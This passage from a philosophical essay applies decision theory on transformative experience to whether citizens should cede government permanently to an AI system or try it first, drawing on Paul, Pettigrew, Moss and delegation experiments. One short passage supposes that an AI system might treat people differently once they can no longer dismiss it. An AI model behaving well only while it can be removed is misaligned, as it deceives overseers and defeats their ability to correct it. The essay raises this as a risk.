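Before adding *r*, the value of discovery, the permanent plan is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2 and the trial is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. If someone compares only the permanent plan with refusal, curiosity can change her decision, because she should accept the plan once *r* is above 2. But if a trial is also available, it is worth 5 more than the permanent plan whatever the value of *r*. A wish to discover can therefore be a reason to try AI control, but it is never a reason to prefer permanent control to a trial that would teach the same thing.

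The trial's lead of 5 comes from the chance to reverse a bad result. That chance is worth 6, because it avoids a loss of 10 with probability 0.6, and running the trial subtracts 1. If the probability of a bad result were 0.1, the chance to reverse it would be worth 1, which would exactly offset the loss from running the trial. At any lower probability, the permanent plan would be better, though still not because of the discovery.

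Paul could object that the citizen doesn't have these numbers, because she cannot know what either result would be like to live through. But she doesn't need all of them to compare the two versions of the plan. The value of a good result is the same in both, so it drops out along with *r*. She only has to judge whether the harm she could avoid by ending the arrangement, multiplied by its probability, is greater than what she would lose by running the trial. She can have a view on that even if she has no idea how pleasant life under the system might be.

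The calculation assumes that citizens could end the trial and restore what they had. It also assumes that they would still recognise a bad result, although the trial may change the people who judge it.

### What a trial might not reveal

The best argument for permanence is that people would not learn the same thing from a trial. A journalist who lives on the minimum wage for a month while his savings stay in the bank learns about sore feet and cheap food, but not what it is like to have nothing to fall back on. Citizens in a five-year trial would similarly know that they could take back the courts and the budget, so they might treat the system's decisions as provisional and still think of themselves as in charge. Only the permanent plan would show them what it is like to have no way back, and what sort of people they would become once they stopped expecting one.

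This objection is serious for anyone who accepts Paul's account of experience. According to McCoy and Ullman, whose work Paul discusses, big decisions are agonising partly because a person has to give up some of her possible selves without having seen what their lives would be like. A trial postpones that loss, so it cannot fully show what living with the loss is like.

Suppose that learning what it is like to have no way back has a further value, *s*. The permanent plan is now worth *r* + *s* − 2. Citizens who begin with a trial can still discover this, because they can make the arrangement permanent if the trial goes well. Religious orders similarly require novices to live in the community for a time before taking final vows. The trial has a 0.4 probability of going well, so starting with one is worth *r* + 0.4*s* + 3. Permanence from the outset is better only if 0.6*s* is greater than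 5, so *s* must be above about 8.3, which is most of the value of a good result.

It is hard to see why anyone would so highly value discovering what life is like under AI control that they cannot end. If a trial goes well, citizens can make the arrangement permanent and discover this a few years later. They miss the discovery only if the trial goes badly and they end it, in which case they never learn what it is like to be trapped in an arrangement they would have ended. A few people might want to know this about themselves, as some want to know how they would behave in battle, but they could find out only by imposing the experience on everyone else.

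A trial is a limited guide to the system's behaviour as well as to its subjects' feelings. An AI system that people can dismiss might treat them differently once they no longer can, so five good years would be weaker evidence about the permanent plan than they appear. This gives citizens a reason to keep the power to end the arrangement even after a successful trial, rather than a reason to make it permanent.

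## Relying on the testimony of others

The citizen can choose out of curiosity only if she ignores how good life under the AI plan would be. Many of Paul's critics think people facing a transformative choice need not ignore this kind of information, because they can ask others who have already had the experience. This reply is promising for parenthood, since billions of people have been parents. It is harder to apply to a form of government that nobody has lived under.

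### The Mystery Closet

In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet. Mary, the colour scientist, reads on a flyer that customers who step inside have an experience almost none of them will have had before. Thousands have gone in, and all said they greatly valued it. Entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but it would be rational for her to go in, because she has excellent evidence that she would be glad she did.

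Contrary to Paul's second premise, a person can know how good or bad an experience is without knowing what it is like. The closet is one example, and there are real ones. Most people do not know what torture is like, but they can rationally turn down an offer of a couple of dollars to undergo it, partly because survivors have said how bad it is. Behaviour can be evidence too. Anyone who watches a dog race along a beach with its tail wagging can tell that it is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog.

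Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa also think Paul's argument would rule out far too much. Suppose Mary escapes from her room and someone asks her on a date. There is a small chance that the date will eventually lead to her becoming a parent, so a full expected-utility calculation has to include the value of parenthood. If she cannot estimate that value, she cannot rationally accept the date, and nearly every decision carries a similar remote possibility. Paul has since narrowed her claim to high-stakes choices, and she accepts that Mary can rely on testimony about the closet. She thinks the problem arises when people who have had an experience disagree widely about its value, as parents do.

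Disagreement alone need not stop anyone from choosing. If half of those who eat durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, Mary can put her chance of liking it at 0.5 and decide how much risk she wants to take. Her uncertainty is like not knowing whether she will get wet walking home, and decision theory handles uncertainty of that kind.

Real testimony is usually messier. Mary reads in a guidebook that many people consider durian a delicacy and a minority find it disgusting, a pen pal calls it the "king of fruits", and her prison guards say it is no big deal. She cannot tell whether the majority is 90 per cent or barely more than half. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa grant that such evidence may not support a precise probability, but point out that familiar things raise the same difficulty. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of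 toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody can say exactly how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, even though no transformative experience is involved.

### Choosing without knowing what it is like

Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017) defend ordinary decision theory more directly. In *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, they observe that Paul's conclusion depends on what she takes to be her culture's model of rational choice, in which people decide by what each outcome would be like for them. According to Villiger's survey, they hold that people whose main concern is not how life feels can often rank their options by other values.

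In his 2015 review of Paul's book, Bykvist argues that if an outcome's value to a person depends on how she would respond to it, then someone considering Dracula's offer has to know how much she would like being a vampire, but she doesn't have to know what being one is like. She will rarely be certain of her response, but the expected-utility rule requires only probabilities that her evidence supports, such as a 0.6 chance that she would love the life and a 0.4 chance that she would hate it. Bykvist thinks findings from social science can be better than none, even though they may be coarse.

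This defence of the rule seems right, but it has a limit, because Bykvist accepts that a chooser may have a genuine problem if she cannot assign even roughly reasonable probabilities to her own later responses.

### Other people's values and one's own

Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, describes how a prospective parent could use other people's reports to calculate the expected utility of becoming a parent. Suppose that 10 per cent of parents value being a parent at 10, 60 per cent value it at 3, and 30 per cent value it at −12. If she uses these shares as her own probabilities, the expected utility is 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8. She can compare this with the value of staying childless, provided that one parent's 10 means roughly the same as another's.

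Paul objects that the result is a fact about a population. No parent in the example values parenthood at −0.8, and the woman making the choice might be one who would value it at 10. Paul says that if she followed the figure anyway, her future would be settled by "Big Data or Big Morality" instead of her own deliberation.

Pettigrew answers that the prospective parent consults the survey to learn about herself. Someone who settles a moral question by following her society's norms learns what other people think is right, which is no guide to what she thinks. A survey of parents, by contrast, is evidence of how the prospective parent would probably respond to being one. Villiger (2021), in *A rational route to transformative decisions*, argues that if she were not allowed to use the survey, she might have to treat every possible value of parenthood as equally likely, and would then know less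 about her own utilities than before.

Paul's character Sally has always expected a child to make her happy, but remains childless because the evidence suggests otherwise. Bykvist sees nothing inauthentic in this, since Sally wants to be happy and has learned something about how to achieve it. Bykvist contrasts this with a case in which she has no view of her own and stays childless because a social scientist told her to, which would hand control of her future to someone else. By the same test, a citizen who reads a survey about AI government before voting is still making her own decision.

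Paul is left with a more practical complaint, which is that the people in the survey may not be much like the chooser.

### Moss's objection and Pettigrew's reply

The philosopher Sarah Moss has turned this complaint into an argument about knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with invented figures for childbirth. In this example, half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A pregnant woman who plans to decline one, or who has not yet decided, cannot conclude that her own chance of a miraculous birth is 50 per cent. She has to consider what Moss calls an alternative reference class, another group to which she may belong and in which the figure is different.

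Moss holds that probabilistic beliefs, like ordinary ones, can count as knowledge. Someone who has discovered a coin's bias may know that it is 60 per cent likely to land heads. Someone who gets the same figure from a usually reliable expert who made it up is justified in accepting it but does not know it. For Moss, a probability gives a person a reason to act only if she knows it, and in a high-stakes decision she does not know it until she has ruled out the relevant alternative classes. A prospective parent can hardly do that, because she may also be anxious, adopting and far from her family, and parents in each of these groups may feel differently from parents in general.

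Pettigrew replies that a rational choice requires justified probabilities, which need not amount to knowledge. He concedes to Moss that a woman who copies one statistic, while aware that other groups might fit her better, is not justified in relying on it. But she can build her doubt into the calculation by giving each group she might belong to a weight, without ruling any out. Suppose that a fifth of women decline an epidural. If 50 per cent of all women call the birth miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline do, then 60 per cent of the others must, because 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50. If a woman thinks she is as likely to decline as to accept, and has no other relevant evidence, her chance of a miraculous birth is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35 per cent.

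Moss's standard also seems too strict outside transformative choices. Pettigrew describes a doctor considering a treatment that cured 98 per cent of patients in trials and made the other 2 per cent severely worse. The doctor cannot rule out that her patient belongs to a group that does badly, so on Moss's view the 98 per cent cure rate would give her no reason to prescribe the treatment. She would surely like better evidence, but it would be odd to say she had no reason at all.

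Pettigrew's argument is the stronger one here, but his method works only if the chooser has some basis for the weights. The pregnant woman knows which way she is leaning on the epidural. Even if nobody has surveyed anxious parents, an anxious woman can draw on what she knows about anxiety. The citizen deciding on the AI plan has much less to draw on.

### Looking for witnesses to AI government

No one lives under the plan yet, so the citizen cannot survey people who do. She can only look for groups whose lives resemble life under the plan in some respect, and judge how far their experience applies.

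The citizen could start with people who already let AI assistants manage much of their day. They could say whether they feel relieved or idle when a system pays their bills and picks their investments, and whether they could still do these things themselves. But they chose the arrangement, can end it at any time, and can go to a human court if the assistant loses their money. A survey of current users would also exclude everyone who gave up. Suppose 100 people try such an assistant, 50 dislike it and stop, and 45 of the remaining 50 are pleased. Then 90 per cent of current users are satisfied, but only 45 per cent of those who tried it. Since nobody could leave the permanent plan, the citizen should use the lower figure, and even that comes entirely from volunteers. Testimony from heavy users would therefore make life under the plan look better than it would be, though it might make the plan's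 material results look worse if their assistants make mistakes that the government's system would not.

Workers in a profession that automation has reorganised did not all volunteer. For example, a translation agency might require all its translators to switch at once to correcting machine translations. A translator there would lose the part of her job that required judgement, and the citizen would lose something similar in more areas of life. But the translator may also earn less, whereas supporters of the plan promise higher incomes. If she says she hates the new arrangement, it is hard to separate the lost judgement from the lost income. She also chose her work because she cared about it, while many citizens have never cared about setting budgets. For both reasons, her testimony would probably make the citizen's estimate too low. Interviewing only people who are still in the profession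 would push it back up, because those who minded most may have left. Either way, the translator still votes and chooses her own doctor, so she cannot say what it would be like to lose those decisions too.

A much larger group, people who live under independent experts such as central banks and constitutional courts, is in a position similar to the public side of the plan. Unelected officials make decisions that affect everyone's mortgage or legal rights, and many people have lived this way all their lives without ever agreeing to it. If they are content, this is some evidence that people can live happily with little say over technical questions. But each body has a limited job, and people's contentment may depend on the democratic oversight that Rost described, which the permanent plan would remove. Also, someone who has never wondered who sets interest rates can't tell us much about what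 it is like not to decide. Relying on this group would bias the estimate upwards, perhaps by a lot.

Unlike the others, people whom a dictator or a colonial power rules without a vote can describe living under one authority that controls the courts, the budget and the army, with nobody independent to appeal to. But many such rulers enrich themselves and jail their critics, whereas the citizen is assuming that the AI system would bring better medicine and fairer courts. If it did, reports of fear and poverty would make her estimate too low. The reports would be hard to interpret in any case. People who remain under a dictator may praise him out of fear, and emigrants are more likely to be people who hated his rule. Even honest reports could also be too favourable, because subjects of a dictatorship often still run their own households and choose their own medical treatment, and they can hope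 that the ruler will die or fall.

### Combining the groups

Under Pettigrew's method, the citizen would weigh these groups against one another. Suppose the permanent plan has a 0.8 chance of turning out well, judging by people who live under independent experts, but a 0.2 chance, judging by people ruled without a vote. With the trial calculation's invented values of 10 for a good result, −10 for a bad one and 0 for refusal, the plan's expected utility is 6 on the first estimate and −6 on the second. If the citizen gives the first group 60 per cent of the weight, the result is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−6) = 1.2, and she should accept. If she gives it 40 per cent, the result is −1.2, and she should refuse.

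A modest change in the weights reverses her decision, and her evidence is not precise enough to set them. More interviews would not help much, because she could know exactly how content both groups are and still not know which one she would come to resemble. Averaging would not cancel the errors either, because none of the four groups has lived under a system that governs well and that nobody can dismiss. People who are content with good government may not stay content if they cannot remove it.

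She could admit this and use the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8. Pettigrew describes two kinds of rule for someone in this position. A liberal rule permits any option that does best on at least one probability in the range, while a conservative rule permits only an option that does best on all of them. If the citizen must choose between the permanent plan and refusal, the liberal rule permits both and the conservative rule permits neither, so neither rule helps her choose.

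Adding the five-year trial changes this. With the same invented values, the trial is worth 1 at the bottom of the range, where the permanent plan is worth −6, and 7 at the top, where the permanent plan is worth 6. Refusal is worth 0 throughout. The trial is therefore the best option across the whole range, and even the conservative rule permits it. Its lead over the permanent plan is fairly secure if people really could end it, because the chance of a bad result never falls below 0.2. Its lead over refusal is fragile. If a failed trial were worth −3 instead of −1, because courts and ministries took years to recover, the trial would be worth −0.6 at the bottom of the range, which is worse than refusal.

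### What the citizen could learn by asking

Testimony is most useful for the parts of the plan that people have already tried separately. Before letting an AI system manage her money or her medical appointments, the citizen can ask others how often it went wrong, whether they missed making the decisions, and how hard it was to take back control. She should seek out people who stopped as well as people who carried on. She could reasonably decide from their reports whether to delegate these tasks, and a government could use the reports to help decide which powers to include in a trial.

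She could also wait for better witnesses. If one town tried AI budgeting for five years, or another country adopted the whole plan, people elsewhere could ask the residents about it. A government running a pilot could choose participants at random and keep interviewing those who dropped out, which would remove much of the bias from surveying enthusiasts. Refusal therefore has an advantage that the trial calculation left out, because a country that waits may learn from another's mistakes.

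No one can yet report what it is like to live permanently under AI control. The first people to live under a government they cannot dismiss will learn what it is like only after they have lost the power to act on what they learn. Others could learn from their testimony, but only if the system governing them has not shaped their approval. Using AI to sort existing reports more finely would not be enough either. Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that AI assistance cannot settle a choice that the values of the options leave open.

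Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa accept that Paul's problem of changing values is genuine. Even ideal testimony would not resolve it. The citizen would still face the problem if everyone living under AI government reported being happy.

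## Deciding by preferences about one's own preferences

Suppose everyone living under AI government reported being happy. The citizen could believe them and still ask whether she wants to become the kind of person who would be happy living that way. She may be able to answer without knowing what that life is like, because the question is about which preferences she wants to have.

### Wanting and wanting to want

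Daniel gambles on his phone most evenings. He wants to place the next bet, but he wishes he didn't want to. That wish is a higher-order preference, because it is about another of his wants. His sister gambles just as much but is glad to be someone who loves a bet. Their betting records alone wouldn't show this difference.

Having a higher-order preference differs from weighing one want against another. Daniel might skip tonight's bet because he needs the money for rent, without minding the urge to gamble. But he does mind the urge, and he would like to be rid of it even in a month when he was winning.

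Suppose a doctor offers Daniel a treatment that would permanently remove his urge to gamble. He has gambled since he was sixteen, so he doesn't know what adult life without the urge would be like, and he expects to care about different things afterwards. Both of Paul's difficulties apply, yet it seems rational for Daniel to accept. He doesn't have to estimate how his new evenings would feel. He also doesn't have to give his present and later values equal weight, because he already prefers the later ones.

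Other people facing a transformative choice could reason the same way. Paul's child-free person, who would come to prefer parenthood if she had a child, can ask which preference she would rather have. If she has long wished that she wanted children, she has a reason to act on the preference she would have as a parent. If the thought of becoming that person dismays her, she has a reason to stay child-free.

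Someone who chooses revelation also acts on a higher-order preference, but she wants to discover who she will become, whoever that is, while Daniel wants one particular change. A preference like his can guide a choice between two unfamiliar lives even when the chooser is equally curious about both. The citizen's question is whether she wants to become someone who is content to let an AI system decide.

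### Governing oneself or deferring

A thoughtful citizen could want to remain someone who minds when she doesn't get to decide. One reason is that people form their values partly by making decisions. *Autonomy by Design*, a paper on AI decision support in medicine, finance and education, divides self-government within a field into skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgements in that field, and the capacity to form values about it that are genuinely one's own. A patient who has to choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one finds out which matters more to her, and she might never find out if a system always chose for her.

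She might also want to stay answerable for what her country does. If its courts imprison an innocent man, she wants to be troubled by it and able to act. Her discontent could also be useful, because if the system's decisions got worse, people who still minded being governed by it would probably be the first to object.

Another person could want the opposite for equally good reasons. A widow who has managed her savings badly for ten years might lie awake worrying about them. She could hand them over to an AI system with a much better record, but she knows she would keep overruling it at the wrong moments. She wants her urge to interfere to fade, just as Daniel wants to lose his urge to bet. The reason can also be moral. A judge who believes that a system would sentence more fairly than she does may think that defendants should not suffer for her attachment to her own judgement. She need not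 see this as giving up her agency, any more than a patient does when he chooses a good surgeon and lets her operate.

However, the widow and the judge want to defer to judgement better than their own. The widow would not want to stay content if the system started losing her money. Broad delegation suits her wish, because she can check the results and dismiss the system. Ceding control would require a different wish, to be content with the system's decisions whether or not they stayed good. Some people may have such a wish, as a nun might want to obey even a foolish superior. But the system's better judgement cannot be the reason for this wish, because the wish is meant to persist even if the system's judgement is no longer better.

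### Does she know what she is wishing for?

A higher-order preference may rest on the same ignorance as the original choice. Daniel knows the urge he wants to lose, but the citizen doesn't know what it is like to be content leaving every important decision to something else. If she wants that contentment because she imagines it would be a relief, she is guessing, and it might feel closer to numbness.

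Some higher-order preferences do not depend on feelings, though. Paul's lobotomy patient can refuse the operation without knowing what the happiness afterwards is like, and the judge's reason for deferring does not depend on how deferring would feel. A chooser can test her preference by asking whether she would keep it if the change felt quite different from what she expects. Daniel probably would, and so would the judge. The widow would if her aim is to stop losing money, but not if it is to sleep better. For someone who mainly wants to feel better, asking what she wants to want does not solve Paul's problem, because the answer still depends on a feeling she cannot know in advance.

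### When both levels change

Even a well-founded higher-order preference may not last. Suppose the citizen now wants to make her own decisions and wants to go on wanting this. After ten years under the permanent plan, she is content to defer and glad to be content. Her earlier and later selves disagree in both their first-order and higher-order preferences. Higher-order preferences can't settle this disagreement as they might settle an inner conflict, because each self's preferences already agree with one another. Appealing to third-order preferences would not help, because those could change too.

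Daniel's case is easier because he expects to be glad of the treatment afterwards too. A chooser can rely on agreement between her present and later selves about which preferences to have. But higher-order preferences may not generally be steadier than others. Daniel's wish to stop has survived hundreds of bets, while the citizen's wish to govern herself might fade once she had no occasion to act on it, particularly if the system also chose her news. If her present and later selves would disagree, she has to either favour the present one because it is choosing, or give each some weight, as Pettigrew proposes.

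### What gives the higher preference authority?

A preference does not gain authority simply by being about another preference. Daniel's wish to lose the urge seems to deserve more weight than the urge itself. But a man who loves playing the piano might likewise wish he didn't, because his parents taught him that music was sinful, and most people would hope that he loses that wish and keeps playing.

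In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) raise a related problem for economists and AI researchers who represent people's values as rankings of options. If someone puts career above relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or under social pressure. Some researchers have tried to solve this by adding preferences about preferences. Edelman and colleagues argue that these additions still rely on judgements about human flourishing and authenticity that come from outside the preferences. This seems right about both the pianist and Daniel. We side with the pianist's love of music because of where his shame came from, and with Daniel's wish to stop gambling because of what it does to his life.

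The citizen therefore has to examine where her higher-order preference comes from. She may wish to defer because she has studied the system's record, or because people have told her for years that her judgement is poor. She may wish to govern herself out of concern for fair courts, or out of vanity. Once she has sorted this out, the decision depends mostly on her reasons. Asking what she wants to want is still a good way to find those reasons, and her answer could reasonably decide the matter if they were evenly balanced. It could not outweigh a much better case on the other side unless, as Chang holds, committing herself can create a new reason.

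### What people will pay to decide

Economists have tried to measure how much people want to decide for themselves. This is difficult because people usually also have a practical reason to keep control, since they know their own tastes. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured in the laboratory how much people value the right to decide, apart from what it helps them get, and found that they do value the right itself. But participants chose projects that also affected other people, so some may have enjoyed power over others more than independence.

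Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, removed this complication in online experiments with 1,422 people. Each participant first made ten choices between two lotteries. In every choice, lottery A offered a 25 per cent chance of 600 points and a 75 per cent chance of 1,600. Lottery B offered equal chances of 600 points and a larger prize. The researchers varied this prize to estimate how large it had to be for the participant to find both lotteries equally good. Someone who cares only about the average payout would find them equally good at a prize of 2,100, because both then pay 1,350 on average.

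The researchers then offered each participant a pair of lotteries that she should have found equally good, and measured how much she would pay to choose between them herself instead of having another person choose for her. She had no reason to care which lottery she got, so anything she paid was for making the choice herself. On average, the value of choosing made up 5.2 per cent of the total value that participants got from the decision. Of the participants, 53.8 per cent would pay to choose, 19.1 per cent put no value on choosing, and 27.1 per cent put a negative value on it. The average was much the same among participants whose choices were highly consistent, so errors in finding the point of indifference probably do not explain that average.

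In another version, a coin toss replaced the other person. The average amount that people would pay to choose fell by half, though 46.7 per cent would still pay something. So part of what people dislike about delegating seems to be having another person decide for them. There is some evidence that they mind delegating to an AI less. In *Delegating in the Age of AI* (2025), Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf ran two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants could delegate to an AI agent or a human one. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that apparent distrust of algorithms may largely be a wish to keep deciding.

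That wish can give way when a system is working towards a clear goal. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary of experiments from an economics institute in Kreuzlingen, Switzerland, reports that most participants happily let an algorithm choose lotteries for them when it picked those with the highest average payout. Clearly fewer delegated to one that used their past choices to try to choose as they would. This is roughly what one would expect if people want an algorithm that judges better than they do, rather than one that imitates their judgement.

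### What people would hand to an AI agent

Lotteries are very different from medical care or a working week. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 imagined tasks in nine areas of life, from booking travel to coping with emotional distress. Each respondent judged one randomly selected task from each area, for a total of 2,601 judgements. The main question was how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

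| Amount of the task | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

The answers depended on the task. For communication, 25.3 per cent of answers gave the AI everything. For mental health and emotional support, only 10.0 per cent did, and 31.8 per cent gave it nothing.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked about trust, privacy, savings and several other matters, and estimated how each was related to the amount people would delegate, from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it). Each extra point of trust in the AI was associated with about 0.47 points more delegation, while each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with only 0.08 points less. This is consistent with people being willing to defer to a judge they trust. Whether people thought a task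 affected their long-term well-being or identity made no detectable difference. If people want to protect the decisions that make them who they are, we would expect them to delegate less of such tasks, but many of the tasks in the study, such as adjusting the heating, hardly affect anyone's identity.

People who had already used AI for a task wanted to delegate about 0.16 more of it. Using AI may have made them more content to defer, or they may have used it because they were already more content to defer. A one-time survey cannot distinguish these explanations, but the difference matters to someone who worries that the plan would change what she wants.

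Respondents who wanted the AI to do at least some of a task also described how it should do it. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2 per cent asked for help or collaboration, 48.0 per cent asked the AI to carry out the task, and 25.6 per cent asked for both. One respondent wanted a system to find appointment times but to ask before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps authority over important decisions. The evidence for this is weaker than the phrase suggests, since only 8.8 per cent of answers explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final say. Many people may have assumed they would keep that authority, as most customers do when they ask a travel agent for help.

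### From small stakes to ceding control

In these studies, many people gave something up to decide for themselves even when deciding gained them nothing, so the wish for self-government is hard to dismiss as a mistake about results. A forecast that lists only better medicine and higher incomes leaves out something such people value. But not everyone seems to have this wish, since more than a quarter of the participants in the lottery experiments would rather not have chosen.

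The size of the effect is much less informative. The 5.2 per cent comes from a choice between two lotteries, which gives no reason to think that most people should cede control of their whole lives to any system that improves their results by slightly more than that. The participants gave up only one decision, and the experimenters had deliberately removed any practical use for making it themselves. Under the permanent plan, people would lose the power to correct mistakes in their courts and hospitals, and that power could easily be worth more to them than any pleasure they take in choosing. The survey by Wheeler and colleagues covers more important matters, but its respondents were imagining AI agents instead of living with them. All of them had used AI before and nearly 62 per cent had a positive view of it, so they may be more willing to delegate than the general public. Someone who agrees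 to let an agent book a flight has also not agreed to give up the power to dismiss it.

These studies also recorded only whether people wanted to choose, while the reply needs evidence about whether they wanted to be people who wanted to choose. Someone who paid to keep a trivial decision might wish she could let such things go, and someone who paid to avoid it might wish she were more decisive. To find out, researchers would have to ask people which attitude they would like to have, and ask them again after they have delegated decisions for a long time.

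Variation between people matters even without that evidence, because a single court system cannot suit both those who want to defer and those who want to decide. If the citizen sincerely wants to become content with deferring, she has a reason to change her own life, but her neighbour may just as sincerely want never to become content with it.

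## Combining the preferences of present and future selves

If the citizen's higher-order preferences would change along with her other values, she cannot use them to decide what to do. Pettigrew thinks that someone in this position should look for a compromise between her present and later selves. The question mattered to him personally because he had spent more than a decade struggling to decide whether to adopt a child, and had seen some friends who became parents start to value time with their child above time with their friends.

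*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) treats a person as a kind of group whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self decides on behalf of them all.

### The weighted sum

Each self has a utility function, which records how much she values every outcome at that time. The chooser gives each self a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. She then multiplies each self's utility for an outcome by that self's weight and adds up the results. The total is the outcome's general utility:

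U(o) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(o)

Here uᵢ(o) is the utility that self i gives to outcome o, wᵢ is the weight of that self, and Σ sums over all the selves. If a person's values never change, all her selves give the same utilities, so the weights make no difference and she gets the ordinary expected-utility answer.

Suppose the citizen's present self rates delegation 2 and self-government 6. If she chose delegation, her later self would rate it 9, and if she chose self-government, her later self would rate that 7. These ratings come from two different possible later selves, each of whom counts only in the outcome where she would exist. With weight w on the present self and 1 − w on the later one, delegation scores 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w, and self-government scores 6w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − w. Delegation scores higher only if w is below 1/3.

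| Weight on the present self | Delegation | Self-government |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 1/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 1/4 | 7.25 | 6.75 |
| 0 | 9 | 7 |

Pettigrew uses a weighted average because he thinks a compromise should be no further from anyone's view than it has to be. If two selves value an outcome at 2 and 9, 11 is a bad compromise because 9 is closer to both. Any figure between 2 and 9 is a weighted average of the two, and moving it closer to one self's value moves it further from the other's. He proves a version of this for any number of selves and outcomes.

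The citizen can't be certain that her later self would give delegation 9, but she can use probabilities, as the prospective parent did with the survey. Pettigrew's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected general utility. Suppose the citizen puts the chance of 9 at 0.8 and the chance of 1 at 0.2. Her later self's expected utility for delegation is then 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4. If her present self's weight is 1/4, delegation's expected general utility is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 7.4 = 6.05, which is less than the 6.75 for self-government. At that weight, she would have to be about 92 per cent sure of the 9 for delegation to score higher.

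The probabilities all come from the present self. Pettigrew sees no need to average them with those of other selves, because every self wants her beliefs to be true and the present self has already used whatever evidence she has. A later self could complain if the citizen had considered only her present wishes, but could hardly complain that she relied on her best estimate of the facts.

### What could set the weights

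Equal weights make the answer depend heavily on the chooser's age, even though they seem fair. Suppose every adult year counts as one self, and all the citizen's selves up to now share her present utilities. At thirty, she has twelve adult years behind her and fifty ahead, so those selves have 12/62 of the weight, about 0.19, and she should delegate. At sixty-six, she has forty-eight behind her and fourteen ahead, so they have about 0.77, and she should refuse. Pettigrew denies that rationality requires equal weights, because they could alienate a person from her own decisions. The thirty-year-old, for example, would be giving up her self-government mainly to satisfy her future selves.

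Many philosophers would give past selves no weight. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to decide partly on the basis of what he wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees. He describes Blandine, who long wanted to play in a band but has just lost that wish and now wants to study physics. If her younger self stayed home to study while her friends went bowling, so that an older Blandine would have good choices, Pettigrew thinks the older Blandine should give some weight to what her younger self wanted. He regards this as closer to a moral obligation than a rational one.

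Another possibility is to give more weight to selves who are closer to the present one. Pettigrew takes this idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters between two selves is how far they share memories, beliefs and values. A left-wing voter who expects to become right-wing in old age could then vote left and give little weight to those later views. The citizen would also not have to defer to a future self she would barely recognise.

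However, weighting by closeness favours staying the same when the change would be largest, so it can make people too attached to the values they happen to have. In an earlier paper, *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew considers declining to adopt a child because his values as a parent would be so unlike his present ones. He writes that "something has gone wrong" if that is his reason for giving his values as a parent little weight. The same could be true of a citizen who refuses to delegate control to AI only because she would come to like it.

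It can also lead a person to undo her own plans. Suppose a citizen's sense of closeness to her future selves falls quickly over the next few years and then more slowly. She votes today for a handover in ten years' time that will bring a year of disruption and better services afterwards. At the time of the vote, she feels about equally close to her selves in the tenth and eleventh years. When the tenth year arrives, the disruption is immediate and the benefits are still a year away, so she votes to cancel, and the money she paid for preparations is wasted. The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that being vulnerable to this kind of loss makes a person irrational. Pettigrew accepts that people who weight their selves by closeness will typically be vulnerable to it, but denies that this makes them irrational.

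Pettigrew largely leaves the weights to the chooser, though he suggests she consider closeness and past sacrifice. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this gives people little practical guidance. Her example is Fernando, who wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that, once retired, he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Closeness favours the charity, but it would equally favour the portraits for Fernanda, who wants them now and would prefer charity once retired. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her later self more weight because that self has better values. Pettigrew's theory allows this, but Fernanda has to work out which values are better before she can use it.

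The objection is serious for the citizen. Even with stipulated utilities and easy arithmetic, she should delegate if she gives her present self a weight of 0.3 and refuse if she gives it 0.4. Few people could say why one of those weights is right and the other wrong. Still, knowing that the threshold is 1/3 helps somewhat. If she finds it obvious that her present values should count for at least half, she can refuse without choosing an exact weight.

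Isaacs rejects the search for a compromise. According to Randell's *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (2023), Isaacs holds that a person's present values can include due consideration for her later ones, as a parent might already care about what her children will want. This view would suit a citizen who cares about the person she will become, but it doesn't protect the later self of a citizen who doesn't care.

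### Putting two selves on one scale

The 2 and the 9 in the example can be averaged only if they are on the same scale. Pettigrew measures a single self's utilities with a method from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The citizen sets the worst outcome she can think of at 0 and the best at 10, then looks for a gamble between them that she finds exactly as good as delegation. If that gamble gives her a 20 per cent chance of the best outcome and an 80 per cent chance of the worst, delegation is worth 2 to her.

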